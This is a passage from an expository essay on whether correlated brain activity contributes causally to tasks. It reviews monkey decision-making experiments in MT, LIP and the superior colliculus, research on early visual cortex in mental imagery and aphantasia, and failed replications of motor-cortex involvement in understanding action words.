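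Suppressing neurons that prefer rightward motion should make a monkey choose right less often, as if the dots were moving slightly more to the left, so the researchers measured the effect as a change in coherence. When the motion lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, suppression had the same effect as shifting coherence by 4.7 percentage points against the neurons' preferred direction. When the motion lasted longer, the shift was only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The monkeys' confidence followed the same pattern.

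This is surprising because the light suppressed the early activity just as much in long trials as in short ones. The monkeys also could not have known at the start of a trial how long it would last, since the durations were mixed at random. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that circuits receiving signals from MT respond to the abnormal activity by drawing on other neurons, but that this takes a few tenths of a second.

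The effect also faded over a session. In the ten longest sessions, it fell from 3.5 points in the first 500 trials to 0.7 afterward, although the light was suppressing the neurons more strongly by then. A researcher who used only long trials or averaged over whole sessions could have concluded that these MT neurons contribute nothing.

However, the light reached only 300 to 500 micrometers into the tissue, so the monkeys could still use many other MT neurons. Katz and colleagues silenced a much larger part of MT, and their monkeys remained impaired throughout each session. If compensation explains their null result in LIP, it must have been much more effective for LIP than for MT. That is plausible, because many areas carry signals like those in LIP, while the evidence about motion may depend more heavily on MT. Compensation would also mean that LIP is one of several components that can perform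 the same function, like A and B in the toy network. Silencing LIP on both sides, along with some of the other areas with similar signals, and testing the monkeys immediately would test this better than silencing one LIP again.

### Recording single decisions

Another weakness of earlier recordings was that researchers had to average a neuron's activity over many trials to see a ramp. This average can rise gradually even if activity jumps suddenly from low to high in every trial, as long as the jump comes at a different moment in each one.

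Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys, which let them follow the neurons' combined activity during a single decision. This activity wandered up and down, as the accumulation model predicts. The model also predicts how activity at different times should be correlated across trials. If a total accumulates independent noise, its variance grows in proportion to time, so the correlation between its values at an earlier time s and a later time t should be √(s/t). The correlation between the values at 100 and 300 milliseconds after accumulation begins should therefore be √(1/3), or about 0.58. If each trial were a straight ramp with its own slope, the correlation would be 1. Once the smoothing of the recordings was taken into account, the correlations in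 LIP closely matched the accumulation model. The signal also helped predict which target the monkey would choose and when.

These results are much better evidence than the old averages that LIP carries a running total, but they do not show that the monkey uses the total in LIP. If another area accumulated the evidence and sent LIP a copy, the copy would fluctuate in the same way and predict the same choices. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* that LIP activity shortly before the eye movement also carries information about whether the choice is correct, but a copy could carry that information too.

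The resemblance also depends on the task. When monkeys have to judge motion in a hurry, LIP activity can distinguish the chosen target less clearly when they have seen enough of the dots to answer correctly than when they are guessing. One explanation is that the slow ramps in the usual task reflect attention moving from the dots to the chosen target after the monkey has decided.

*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) describes two monkeys that first looked at a neutral target to show that they had decided, and only later looked at another target to show which direction they had chosen. The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions. Largely separate groups of neurons predicted when the monkey would stop deliberating and which direction it would choose. Activity in the group that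 predicted the choice tended to change before activity in the group that predicted the timing, as would happen if information passed from the first group to the second. But both groups could also have been following signals from elsewhere, and the researchers say that testing how the two are coordinated will require interventions and recordings from several areas.

Detailed recordings can be more useful for designing such interventions. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded from LIP and the superior colliculus at the same time. Activity in the two areas looked similar when averaged over trials, but in single trials it wandered in LIP and came in sudden bursts in the colliculus. The researchers therefore proposed that the colliculus detects when the accumulated evidence has reached the threshold.

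If silencing the colliculus on one side raised the threshold for one target, monkeys should choose that target less often and take longer to choose it. Their choices should also depend more reliably on the motion, because they would be using more evidence. All three predictions held. Choices of the affected target took 0.18 seconds longer, whereas simple eye movements to it took only 0.05 seconds longer. In the model that best fitted the behavior, the threshold rose by 32 percent, compared with 7 percent after injections of salt water. Activity in LIP also built up for longer and reached a higher level before the monkey responded.

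The experiment is good evidence that the colliculus helps end the decision. We would expect the longer buildup in LIP if the colliculus receives the total from LIP, but also if both areas receive it from a third area.

Even in areas that clearly contribute to a task, part of the correlation between neural activity and choice may come from elsewhere. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) studied the visual areas MT and V4 in four monkeys. Silencing either area with muscimol impaired performance on the task the monkeys were doing. The drug stopped the neurons from firing, but electrodes still picked up slower electrical signals, which partly reflect input from other areas.

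Before the silencing, the strength of these signals was weakly related to the monkeys' choices. At frequencies of 70 to 150 cycles per second, the choice probability was 0.521, and it fell to 0.501 when the neurons stopped firing. At 30 to 70 cycles per second, it fell only from 0.526 to 0.521. Neurons that aren't firing can't send signals, so the remaining correlation must have come from signals from outside the silenced tissue.

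## Early visual cortex in mental imagery

When people picture an apple with their eyes closed, scans often show activity specific to the apple in early visual cortex, the first areas of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The eyes are sending no information about the apple, so this activity must start elsewhere in the brain. It could be part of having a mental image, or only a side effect of activity in other areas.

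### Pictures or descriptions

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists argued about what form mental images take in the brain. Zenon Pylyshyn thought they were descriptions, made of the same kind of representation as language, like a list of directions through a town. Stephen Kosslyn thought they were depictions, like a street map. As Kosslyn (2005) explains in *Mental Images and the Brain*, each part of a depiction corresponds to a part of the object, and distances within it reflect distances on the object.

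People take longer to scan between two points in a mental image when the points are farther apart, as if they were looking across a picture. Pylyshyn replied that people know roughly how long it takes to look across a real scene and may be reproducing that delay. Both views fit the behavior, so Kosslyn and others looked for depictions in the brain. Early visual cortex was an obvious place to look because its areas are laid out like maps, with neighboring points in view activating neighboring patches of cortex. The largest of these maps is the primary visual cortex, also called area 17 or V1.

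In Kosslyn's theory, the temporal lobe stores shapes in a compressed form that has no spatial layout. When someone pictures a donkey, the frontal lobes retrieve information about its parts and activate the stored shape so strongly that the activity spreads backward into early visual cortex, which Kosslyn calls the "visual buffer". There it forms a pattern with the layout of a donkey. Other areas can then inspect part of this pattern, for example to judge whether a donkey's ears are longer than an ear of corn.

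If mental imagery uses the map of the visual field in area 17, larger mental images should activate a larger part of that map. Kosslyn and his colleagues asked people to memorize line drawings and then, with their eyes closed, picture them at one of three sizes. The smallest images activated the part of area 17 that handles the center of the visual field, and larger ones activated parts that handle larger objects. Other laboratories had found no activity in area 17 during imagery, but they had compared imagery with resting in the dark. Kosslyn's team found that area 17 was more active during such rest than while people listened to words, so subtracting the resting activity had hidden the effect of imagery.

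This did not explain every null result. Another group used a listening task for comparison and still found no activity in area 17 when people imagined building a figure out of blocks. In a review of more than 50 studies, Kosslyn and William Thompson concluded that early visual cortex tends to be active when people have to picture fine details of shape, but not when they only need to keep track of where things are.

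### Disrupting the visual buffer

In *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999) tried to show that activity in area 17 contributes to imagery. Participants closed their eyes, pictured sets of stripes and compared them, for example by judging which set had longer stripes. Scans showed activity in area 17 during the task. The researchers also applied repeated magnetic pulses to the middle of the occipital lobes before participants did the task. Participants performed worse after the pulses than after sham stimulation, and Kosslyn reports that the impairment was about the same when they could see the stripes as when they had to imagine them.

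The impairment of vision shows that the pulses were strong enough to disturb visual processing. But the pulses may have impaired both tasks similarly by disrupting something else the tasks share, such as comparing lengths. The sham condition can control for participants' expectations, but not for the effects of stimulating cortex in general. As with the Braille readers, the experiment is better evidence about the occipital cortex as a whole than about area 17.

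Surgery on one patient gave more direct evidence about the images themselves. Martha Farah and colleagues tested a woman before and after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes. They had her imagine approaching an object until it no longer fit in her mental view. If an animal two meters long fills the view when it seems to be four meters away, the view is about 28 degrees wide. If it fills the view at eight meters, the view is only about 14 degrees wide.

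After the operation, the patient's mental images were about half as wide as before, but just as tall. Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite side of the visual field but represents its full height, so losing one lobe should make images narrower but not shorter. General damage or fatigue would not explain why only the width changed. However, the patient presumably knew that she could now see only half as much, and might have adjusted her answers to match. The surgery also removed much more than area 17.

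Kosslyn's third argument uses scans of 16 people who judged the shapes of imagined letters. Those with less blood flow in area 17 answered more slowly, with a correlation of −0.65. This correlation would appear if people used the activity in area 17 to answer, but also if people who retrieve shapes quickly send a stronger copy of the shape back to area 17.

### Imagery after brain damage

Bartolomeo, Liu and Spagna (2023) argue in *Colors in the mind's eye* that mental imagery does not depend on early visual cortex, because it can survive that area's destruction. One patient they review had cortical blindness (blindness caused by damage to visual cortex) but could still form mental images. Others could no longer recognize objects by sight but could still imagine them.

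Paolo Bartolomeo studied one such patient, Madame D, an amateur painter who had bleeding on both sides of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. She could no longer recognize objects, faces or words by sight, and the world looked gray to her. Yet she said she could picture colors perfectly well, and she made no errors on a set of questions about how things look, such as whether spinach or bay leaves are the darker green and whether cherries or strawberries are the lighter red.

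Patients can answer some questions about appearance without forming an image. They might work out whether a capital A is wider at the top or the bottom by remembering how to write it, or know that bananas are yellow because they have often heard it. These strategies are much less likely to help them compare two shades of green. Madame D's case is therefore good evidence that people can imagine colors they cannot see.

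Her case is weaker evidence about early visual cortex, because the bleeding was farther forward and mostly in the white matter, the fibers that connect areas. If it cut all the fibers that carry signals back from the temporal lobe, she was imagining colors without the visual buffer, but nobody can be sure that it did. The case of the cortically blind patient bears more directly on Kosslyn's theory. However, that patient was unaware of being blind, and reports of mental images are harder to trust from someone who mistakenly reports seeing. The patient may also have had some working visual cortex despite being blind.

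### The fusiform imagery node

In 2021 Alfredo Spagna and colleagues combined the results of 27 fMRI studies of imagery. Bartolomeo and colleagues report that one small region of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was active whatever people imagined, including faces and colors. The researchers named it the fusiform imagery node. A separate statistical analysis showed no evidence of imagery-related activity in early visual cortex.

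This conflicts with Kosslyn and Thompson's review, but they looked for the conditions under which activity appears, while Spagna and colleagues looked for activity that recurs across many kinds of imagery. An area that is active only when people picture fine details could easily show up in the first analysis but not the second.

Damage that abolishes imagery also tends to involve areas farther forward than early visual cortex. *The Architect Who Lost the Ability to Imagine* (Thorudottir, Sigurdardottir and colleagues, 2020) describes an architect who lost his mental imagery after a stroke on both sides of the brain. To find areas that only he had lost, the study compared his brain damage with that of three patients with similar strokes and another architect whose stroke affected only the right hemisphere. *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues,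 2025) cites his case among those that suggest extensive damage to the left temporal lobe can impair every kind of visual imagery.

The largest collection of such cases comes from Kutsche, Howard and colleagues, in *Lesions Causing Aphantasia are Connected to the Fusiform Imagery Node* (Cortex, 2026). They searched the medical literature for people who had lost their mental images after brain damage, and found 12. In only five did the damage overlap the fusiform imagery node. They then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find areas whose activity rises and falls with that of the damaged areas. All 12 damaged areas were connected to the node in this sense. The connection was also specific to loss of imagery in a comparison with 887 lesions that had caused other symptoms.

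The evidence is too weak to support the description in Neuroscience News' *Brain's "On-Switch" for Imagination Found* of the region as a switch that must be working for anyone to have mental images. In seven of the 12 patients the damage missed the node, and "connected" here refers to correlated activity in other people's brains. The scans don't show that the node had stopped working in those seven patients. They might have lost imagery because the damage disturbed the node from a distance (an off-target effect), or because each lost something else that imagery needs. *Exploring the neural basis of visual imagination*, from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that employs the lead researchers, leaves open whether the node could produce images independently or has to work with other regions.

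Even if the node is essential, Kosslyn could still be right about early visual cortex. On his theory, the temporal lobe must supply shapes before an image can form, so damage there should abolish imagery too, and the node might be an upstream cause of the image. Only patients who lose early visual cortex and keep detailed images would refute his claim. Bartolomeo (2026), in *Aphantasia and the Mechanisms of Visual Mental Imagery*, thinks the evidence from patients and scans is strong enough to reject the idea that imagery depends on early visual cortex. He attributes imagery to interactions among the node, other high-level visual areas, and frontal and parietal networks.

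### Images that nobody reports

Roughly 1 to 4 percent of people say they have never been able to form mental images, a condition known as aphantasia. Studying them is another way to test whether activity in early visual cortex is enough for an image. If it is, people who have no images should lack that activity.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people with and without aphantasia while they tried to imagine visual patterns. A classifier could decode from activity in primary visual cortex which pattern they were trying to imagine, equally well in both groups.

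However, in people with aphantasia, the informative activity was on the same side as the pattern they were trying to imagine, whereas the brain processes a seen pattern on the opposite side. Chang and colleagues also found that a classifier could transfer between seeing and imagining in people with ordinary imagery, which suggests that the brain represents seen and imagined patterns similarly. The classifier failed to transfer in people with aphantasia, whose visual cortex also responded less strongly than that of people with ordinary imagery when they looked at something.

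Some philosophers and scientists think people with aphantasia have unconscious mental images, and Chang and colleagues' results seem to support them. *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery in aphantasia* draws the opposite conclusion. This reply argues that activity is usually identified as imagery by its resemblance to the activity produced by seeing. The activity in aphantasia lacks this resemblance, so the reply concludes that it isn't imagery, conscious or unconscious.

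Both sides accept the scan results, and much of their disagreement is about what "imagery" means. People with aphantasia have imagery if the word means whatever happens in visual cortex when someone tries to picture a thing, but they lack it, at least in primary visual cortex, if it requires activity that resembles seeing. Chang and colleagues take a position in between, describing a representation related to imagery but with less sensory information, or with that information in a changed form.

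The results show that stimulus-specific activity in primary visual cortex isn't enough for a conscious image. However, the activity in people with aphantasia differed from its normal form, so the normal form might still be enough. It is also unclear whether the activity has any function in them, since brains, like artificial networks, can contain decodable information that they don't use. The classifier might also have partly picked up where people were directing their attention.

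### Remembered stripes

People can also hold a picture in memory without reporting an image of it. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present in weak and strong imagers* (Weber, Christophel and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 people who reported weak imagery with 20 who reported strong imagery. Each participant saw two striped patches, one after the other, and then a number indicating which one to remember. After ten seconds, they turned a third patch to match the remembered angle.

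The researchers could reconstruct the remembered angle from activity in early visual cortex throughout the delay. They soon could no longer reconstruct the angle of the other patch, so the signal was not just left over from seeing the stripes. Reconstruction was equally accurate in both groups. The data were about five times more likely if strong imagers had no extra information in early visual cortex than if they did. Theories that equate memory with imagery predict that strong imagers would have more.

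Most of the weak imagers had some imagery. On a questionnaire with scores from 16 (no images) to 80 (extremely vivid), they averaged 41, and only five scored below 32, a common cutoff for aphantasia. The angle was recoverable in those five too, but five people are too few to show that their signals were as strong as the other participants'.

Participants whose remembered angle was easier to reconstruct also reproduced it more precisely, with a correlation of 0.73. The relationship was similar in weak and strong imagers. Early visual cortex may therefore help people remember the stripes whether or not they picture them. But if another area held the memory and sent a copy to early visual cortex, people with more precise memories would presumably also have clearer copies. Disrupting early visual cortex during the delay could tell these explanations apart.

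### Only for fine detail

In *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, Dijkstra (2024) proposes that early visual cortex contributes to imagery only when people imagine fine visual details. Each neuron there responds to a tiny part of the visual field, so its activity depends on the exact position and angle of edges. When people imagine a tree, its branches may shift from moment to moment and differ between attempts. Averaging over attempts could hide activity that was present in each one, and averaging over 27 studies with different tasks would hide even more.

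Experiments that control the details give more consistent results. When people imagined a bow-tie shape lying horizontally, activity followed the horizontal line on the map in early visual cortex, and when they imagined it upright, activity followed the vertical line. In another study, researchers measured how each part of early visual cortex responded to simple striped patterns in pictures, and could then predict which of several artworks a person was imagining.

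But many mental images have few details. In one experiment, people imagined someone walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. Afterward, most said they had not imagined basic features such as the color of the ball or the person's clothes. On Dijkstra's view, such images need not involve early visual cortex, and patients who have lost it could still form them.

This explanation would fit the patients, but researchers have not yet measured how detailed their images are. If Dijkstra is right, a patient without early visual cortex should be able to picture a zebra but struggle to compare the widths of its stripes. Madame D's success with shades of green is consistent with this prediction, because judging a shade doesn't require a precise layout. Kosslyn mentions unpublished tests in which damage to area 17 made it harder for patients to form sharp images in the affected part of the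 visual field, as Dijkstra would expect.

To account for aphantasia, Dijkstra distinguishes what a detailed image needs from what is enough to make it conscious. Detailed activity in early visual cortex might reach awareness only if it is coupled to activity in frontal and parietal areas. Liu and colleagues found some support for this kind of disconnection in aphantasia. They scanned ten people with ordinary imagery and ten with aphantasia while asking them about the appearance of things, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Similar visual areas were active in both groups, but in people with aphantasia, activity in the fusiform imagery node was less closely linked to frontal and parietal activity.

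Chang and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation, that the pattern in primary visual cortex already has the wrong form and so might produce no visual experience even with normal connections to the rest of the brain. The same people could have both differences, and either could result from the lack of images rather than cause it.

### Images made by suppressing activity

*Spiking the Mind* (Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson, 2026) questions the common assumption that imagery makes neurons in early visual cortex fire more, as seeing does. The signals for a mental image have to travel backward from higher areas, and such feedback usually adjusts the firing of neurons that are already active rather than making neurons fire on its own. In monkeys, for example, stimulating the frontal eye field increased firing in the visual area V4 only when the animal was looking at something that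 the V4 neurons respond to.

Neurons in early visual cortex fire spontaneously even in the dark. Koenig-Robert and colleagues propose that imagery reshapes this activity, mostly by suppressing neurons that represent anything other than the imagined object. A made-up example shows how this could work, using three groups of neurons, each of which responds most to lines at a different angle. The numbers are firing rates, in spikes per second, when a person imagines a vertical line.

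| | Vertical | Horizontal | Diagonal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous activity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| If imagery drives neurons | 11 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| If imagery suppresses the others | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In both cases the vertical group fires more than the others, so a classifier could recover the imagined line. But average firing rises in one case and falls in the other. Researchers who measured only the average could conclude that imagery did not involve early visual cortex, or even that imagery suppressed it. An fMRI scan would not resolve this either, because its signal follows the input to an area more closely than the firing of the area's neurons, and so can rise even while firing falls.

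The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments on adaptation. When people look at stripes for a while, the neurons that respond to those stripes become less responsive. Looking at a faint version of the same stripes increases this adaptation, so if imagery drives the same neurons, imagining the stripes should increase it too. In an experiment by Pace and colleagues, imagining the stripes instead reversed the adaptation, apparently by suppressing neurons that prefer stripes at right angles to the imagined ones. But this is an inference from what people saw afterward. No one has yet recorded the firing of neurons in human early visual cortex during imagery.

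The hypothesis also suggests a reason for aphantasia. If the visual cortex is too excitable, feedback may be unable to suppress enough of its spontaneous activity to form an image. Researchers have found that people with more excitable visual cortex tend to have weaker imagery, and that reducing its excitability with a weak electric current through the scalp strengthened imagery. The second finding comes from an intervention, so it is better evidence than decoding that visual cortex contributes to imagery. However, such currents spread widely, and an effect on the strength of imagery need not mean that early visual cortex contains the image. Early visual cortex might instead be a standing condition that works better with less background noise.

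Koenig-Robert and colleagues explain why scans of early visual cortex can look inconsistent, but not why patients without it might still have images, since without those neurons there would be no spontaneous activity to reshape. But they suggest that feedback drives neurons in higher visual areas, and images without fine detail might depend on those. The two proposals are compatible because Dijkstra mainly addresses which images involve early visual cortex, while Koenig-Robert and colleagues mainly address how it represents them.

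### Having an image or answering a question

Most of these experiments measured how well people answered questions about appearance, which people with aphantasia usually do well. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) describes an experiment in which people saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and had to reproduce its angle nine seconds later. In half the trials, they also had to remember a sequence of dots during the delay, which was meant to stop them from using words or other substitutes for an image. People with the lowest possible imagery scores did as well as everyone else.

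Researchers have suggested that people with aphantasia may have ordinary images but describe them differently, may fail to notice their images, may have unconscious ones, or may have none and use other strategies. Phillips argues that none of these proposals explains all the evidence. He thinks most people with aphantasia lack images of what objects look like but still have spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they are arranged. Spatial imagery would explain why they can judge whether two drawings show the same shape from different angles.

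People with aphantasia can also compare the reds of cherries and strawberries, a task spatial imagery wouldn't help anyone do. Eight of the ten whom Liu and colleagues scanned said that they tend to break pictures down into lists of labels and recall the labels later. The method may therefore vary from person to person, and from question to question in the same person.

People can clearly answer questions about appearance without a conscious image, but early visual cortex may still contribute when someone does use one. The 1999 experiment suggests that the occipital cortex helped its participants compare stripes, just as it seems to help some blind people read Braille, although other people can do the same task without that contribution. Weber and colleagues' results raise the possibility that early visual cortex also helps people remember stripes when they have no image of them.

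If the task is experiencing an image, correct answers are poor evidence that someone has done it, and researchers have to rely more on what people report. A drop in performance after magnetic pulses doesn't show that the images faded, and the activity that Chang and colleagues decoded occurred in people who said they saw nothing. The patients who kept their images suggest that at least some imagery doesn't need early visual cortex. The best evidence that sharp or full-sized images do need it is still the woman whose images narrowed after surgery, along with Kosslyn's unpublished cases.

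Repeating the 1999 experiment while measuring both performance and vividness would help show what early visual cortex does in this task. Participants with and without aphantasia could compare remembered stripes after pulses to the occipital cortex or to another part of the brain, and those with imagery could also rate how vivid their images were. If early visual cortex helps people answer but does not produce the experience, pulses to the occipital cortex should impair both groups' answers without making the images less vivid. If it contributes only to the experience, the pulses should make the images less vivid without making the answers less accurate.

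## Motor cortex in understanding action words

Kosslyn thought that people picture a donkey partly with the brain areas they use to see one. According to a similar theory about language, people understand the word "kick" partly with the areas they use to kick. Motor cortex often becomes active when people read action words, but critics think this activity is only a side effect of understanding them.

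### The leg area and the word "kick"

Motor cortex contains a rough map of the body, with the leg at the top of the brain, the arm and hand lower down the side, and the face lower still. In *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*, Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004) scanned 14 people while they silently read 50 words each for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". In separate scans, the participants moved their tongue, a finger or a foot.

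Arm words activated some of the same motor areas as finger movements, and leg words activated some of the same areas as foot movements. Face words activated an area next to the one for tongue movements, perhaps because words like "bite" and "chew" involve the jaw more than the tongue. The participants did not know the purpose of the study, and the researchers had told them not to move.

Hauk and colleagues explained the overlap by Donald Hebb's principle that neurons which often fire together strengthen their connections. People often hear or say "kick" when someone is kicking, so the neurons for the word and the movement join into one network. In the strong version of this theory, a person understands the word when the whole network becomes active. *Brain correlates of action word memory revealed by fMRI* calls this the full "ignition" of the circuit. The motor activity would then be part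 of understanding the word. The theory is an example of embodied cognition, the view that thinking relies on the brain's systems for perceiving and acting.

*Action/Verb processing* describes fMRI results as divergent and reports a meta-analysis that found no consistent activation in motor or premotor areas.

### Activity that spreads from a concept

In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza proposed a different explanation of the motor activity. In their account, a reader recognizes the word "kick" and retrieves an abstract concept of kicking, which the brain stores outside its sensory and motor areas. Activity then spreads from the concept to the connected leg area. It may start to spread before the reader has fully retrieved the concept, so the motor activity can occur during understanding as well as after it. Either way, the motor activity would be a result of retrieving the concept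 and not part of retrieving it, just as Pavlov's dogs salivated because they heard a bell but didn't need to salivate to hear it.

Spreading activation can explain many correlates of a task, because a component may become active just by being connected to one that performs the task. It also predicts the map that Hauk and colleagues found. If the concept of kicking is connected to the movement of kicking, the word "kick" will activate the leg area of motor cortex and not the hand area, whether or not that activity contributes to understanding.

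The timing of motor activity does not easily decide between the two theories, although some researchers hoped it would. Vukovic (2016) cites recordings in which the brain's motor-related responses to different kinds of words diverge within 80 to 200 milliseconds. That seems to leave little time to retrieve a concept first, but it may be enough, because signals can pass between cortical areas in a few tens of milliseconds. A concept retrieved at 100 milliseconds could affect motor cortex well before 200. A late response would not refute the embodied theory either, since people may keep working out a word's meaning for half a second or more.

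The timing is also uncertain. *Dissociable electrophysiological correlates of semantic access of motor and non-motor concepts* reports that brain responses to motor and non-motor verbs differed early, but found no evidence that the difference came from motor cortex. Researchers can also test how excitable the hand area of motor cortex is by applying a magnetic pulse to it and measuring the resulting twitch in the hand. *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* (2009) used pulses 170, 350 and 500 milliseconds after a verb appeared, and found that action verbs changed the size of the twitch only at 500 milliseconds.

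An intervention gives better evidence about where the motor activity comes from. In *The Origin of Word-related Motor Activity*, Papeo, Lingnau and colleagues (2014) applied repeated pulses to a part of the left temporal lobe that responds to verbs. The pulses impaired people's processing of verb meanings and removed the usual difference between motor cortex's responses to action verbs and to other verbs. The motor activity therefore seems to depend on earlier processing in the temporal area, as Mahon and Caramazza's theory implies. But the motor activity could still be a later step in understanding, so researchers also need to test whether disturbing motor cortex affects understanding.

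### Faster responses to "kick"

Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2005, in *Functional links between motor and language systems*. Participants decided whether strings of letters were real words, and the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the arm or leg area of the left hemisphere 150 milliseconds after each string appeared. Participants responded faster to words for arm actions than to words for leg actions when the pulse was to the arm area, and faster to words for leg actions when it was to the leg area.

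Because the effect depended on both the place stimulated and the word, the noise or discomfort of the pulses can't explain it. The effect also suggests that the motor activity is more than an unused copy, but it is weak evidence that the activity is part of understanding. People recognize "nurse" faster if they have just read "doctor", but this doesn't show that doctors are part of what "nurse" means. A 2008 post on the blog Talking Brains makes this objection, arguing that the experiment shows only an association between the meaning of "kick" and the movement. If activity can spread from the concept to the leg area, it can probably also spread back when a pulse activates the leg area. The leg area would then resemble component D in the toy network, which affected the output only when an experimenter forced it on.

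The pulses also made responses faster, whereas disrupting a constituent should usually make them slower or less accurate. According to *The Body of Evidence*, the faster responses have been attributed to the low intensity of the pulses. That is plausible, but if a theory can explain both faster and slower responses after the fact, either result supports it less. People can also often tell that "kick" is a word without thinking much about what it means.

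A later experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *Motor Cortex Contributes to Word Comprehension*, avoids some of these problems. Vukovic and colleagues applied repeated pulses to the motor cortex of 28 volunteers. Pulses within 200 milliseconds of a word's appearance slowed responses to action words when participants judged the words' meanings, but not when they decided whether the words were real. This result is closer to what the embodied theory predicts, but it could also occur if the pulses sent noise back to a concept stored elsewhere.

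The effect may also depend on what people do with a word. In a 2008 study by Barbara Tomasino and colleagues, pulses to motor cortex affected the processing of action verbs when participants deliberately imagined the movements, but not when they read silently or judged how common the verbs were. Motor cortex might therefore contribute to imagining a kick, which readers can do but don't have to.

### Too many positive results

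*Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension stand on solid ground?* (Solana and Santiago, 2022) reviewed 43 studies that used magnetic pulses or weak electric currents to test the theory. Forty supported it, but the details often conflicted. In 2005, for example, Giovanni Buccino and colleagues found that listening to sentences about hand actions made the twitches in hand muscles smaller. A larger replication in 2015 found that such sentences made the twitches bigger, and that sentences about foot actions had no effect on foot muscles.

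Solana and Santiago examined the studies' p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If there is an effect and the studies are large enough to detect it, most should be close to 0. The p-values in this literature did not cluster near 0 clearly enough to show that the effects were real.

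The review also estimated that the studies had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. Even if the effect was real, a 30 percent chance would mean only about 13 of the 43 studies should have found it, but 40 did. The most likely reason is that researchers published their positive results and not many of their negative ones, or tried several analyses until one gave a positive result. *Worse than expected*, a later paper by the same two researchers, reanalyzed the literature with a different statistical method.

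These analyses show that counting positive studies is a poor way to find out whether motor cortex contributes to understanding action words. They do not show that it contributes nothing. Preregistered studies are more informative because the researchers commit to their methods and analysis before they see the data. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) tested a famous finding that people move their hand away from their body faster after reading a sentence that describes a movement in that direction, such as "close the drawer". The effect did not appear across 18 laboratories, although both researchers who first reported it took part.

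### Drumming while remembering verbs

Another influential experiment used movement instead of magnetic pulses to occupy the motor system. In 2013 Zubaida Shebani and Pulvermüller showed 15 people four arm words, such as "peel" and "clap", or four leg words, such as "hop" and "jog". The participants then had to remember the words for six seconds while drumming a difficult rhythm as fast as they could with their hands or feet. Drumming with the hands caused more errors with arm words, and drumming with the feet caused more errors with leg words. General distraction can't explain this, because it should affect both kinds of word similarly.

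Montero-Melis, van Paridon and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for embodiment*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 77 Swedish speakers. They used 52 arm words and 52 leg words, and electronic drum pads to check that people kept drumming. The errors did not depend on whether the words matched the moving limbs. The data were 91 times more likely if there was no such effect than if there was one. In the researchers' reanalysis, the 2013 data were only 1.7 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none.

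This is strong evidence that the original result was a fluke, so it removes one of the best arguments for the embodied theory. It is weaker evidence that motor cortex plays no part in understanding, because people can remember four words for six seconds by repeating their sounds, and drumming may leave enough of motor cortex free to process a verb.

In a related experiment, *Movement priming of EEG/MEG brain responses for action-words*, participants started each trial by moving a finger or a foot and then responded to an action word. The movement changed the brain's early responses to hand and leg words, but not the participants' behavior. We would expect this if the affected activity was only correlated with the task, although the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference in behavior.

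### Understanding without the movement

If motor activity is necessary for understanding action words, people who lose motor cortex should understand those words less well. *An investigation of semantic similarity judgments about action and non-action verbs* cites a few studies in which damage to left motor areas impaired people's understanding of action verbs. Some of these patients also had trouble with action concepts in tasks that did not involve words. But strokes and degenerative diseases seldom affect motor cortex alone, and several reports of patients who struggled with action words did not include their performance on other words.

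Evidence from more localized damage gives the theory less support. Twenty patients with damage in or near the brain's map of the body took tests before surgery. Those with tumors near the left hemisphere's hand area were worse at mentally rotating pictures of hands, so the damage affected how they thought about hands, but they performed normally on verbal tasks.

Mahon and Caramazza also cited people with apraxia, who have difficulty making skilled movements even though they aren't paralyzed. Some can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and explain what it is for, so people can keep a concept after losing the ability to carry out the action. But apraxia often results from damage to the parietal lobe, so these patients' motor cortex may still respond to words.

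People born without arms have never had the motor experience of throwing with an arm. In *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019) tested two people born with severely reduced upper limbs and found no sign that they understood verbs for hand actions less efficiently than other people. If so, the task of understanding "throw" doesn't always require a motor program for throwing with the arm. People with arms might still use their arm area when they read the word, as some blind people seem to use their occipital cortex for Braille. People born without arms also often learn to do manual tasks with their feet, and might understand the verbs through those movements.

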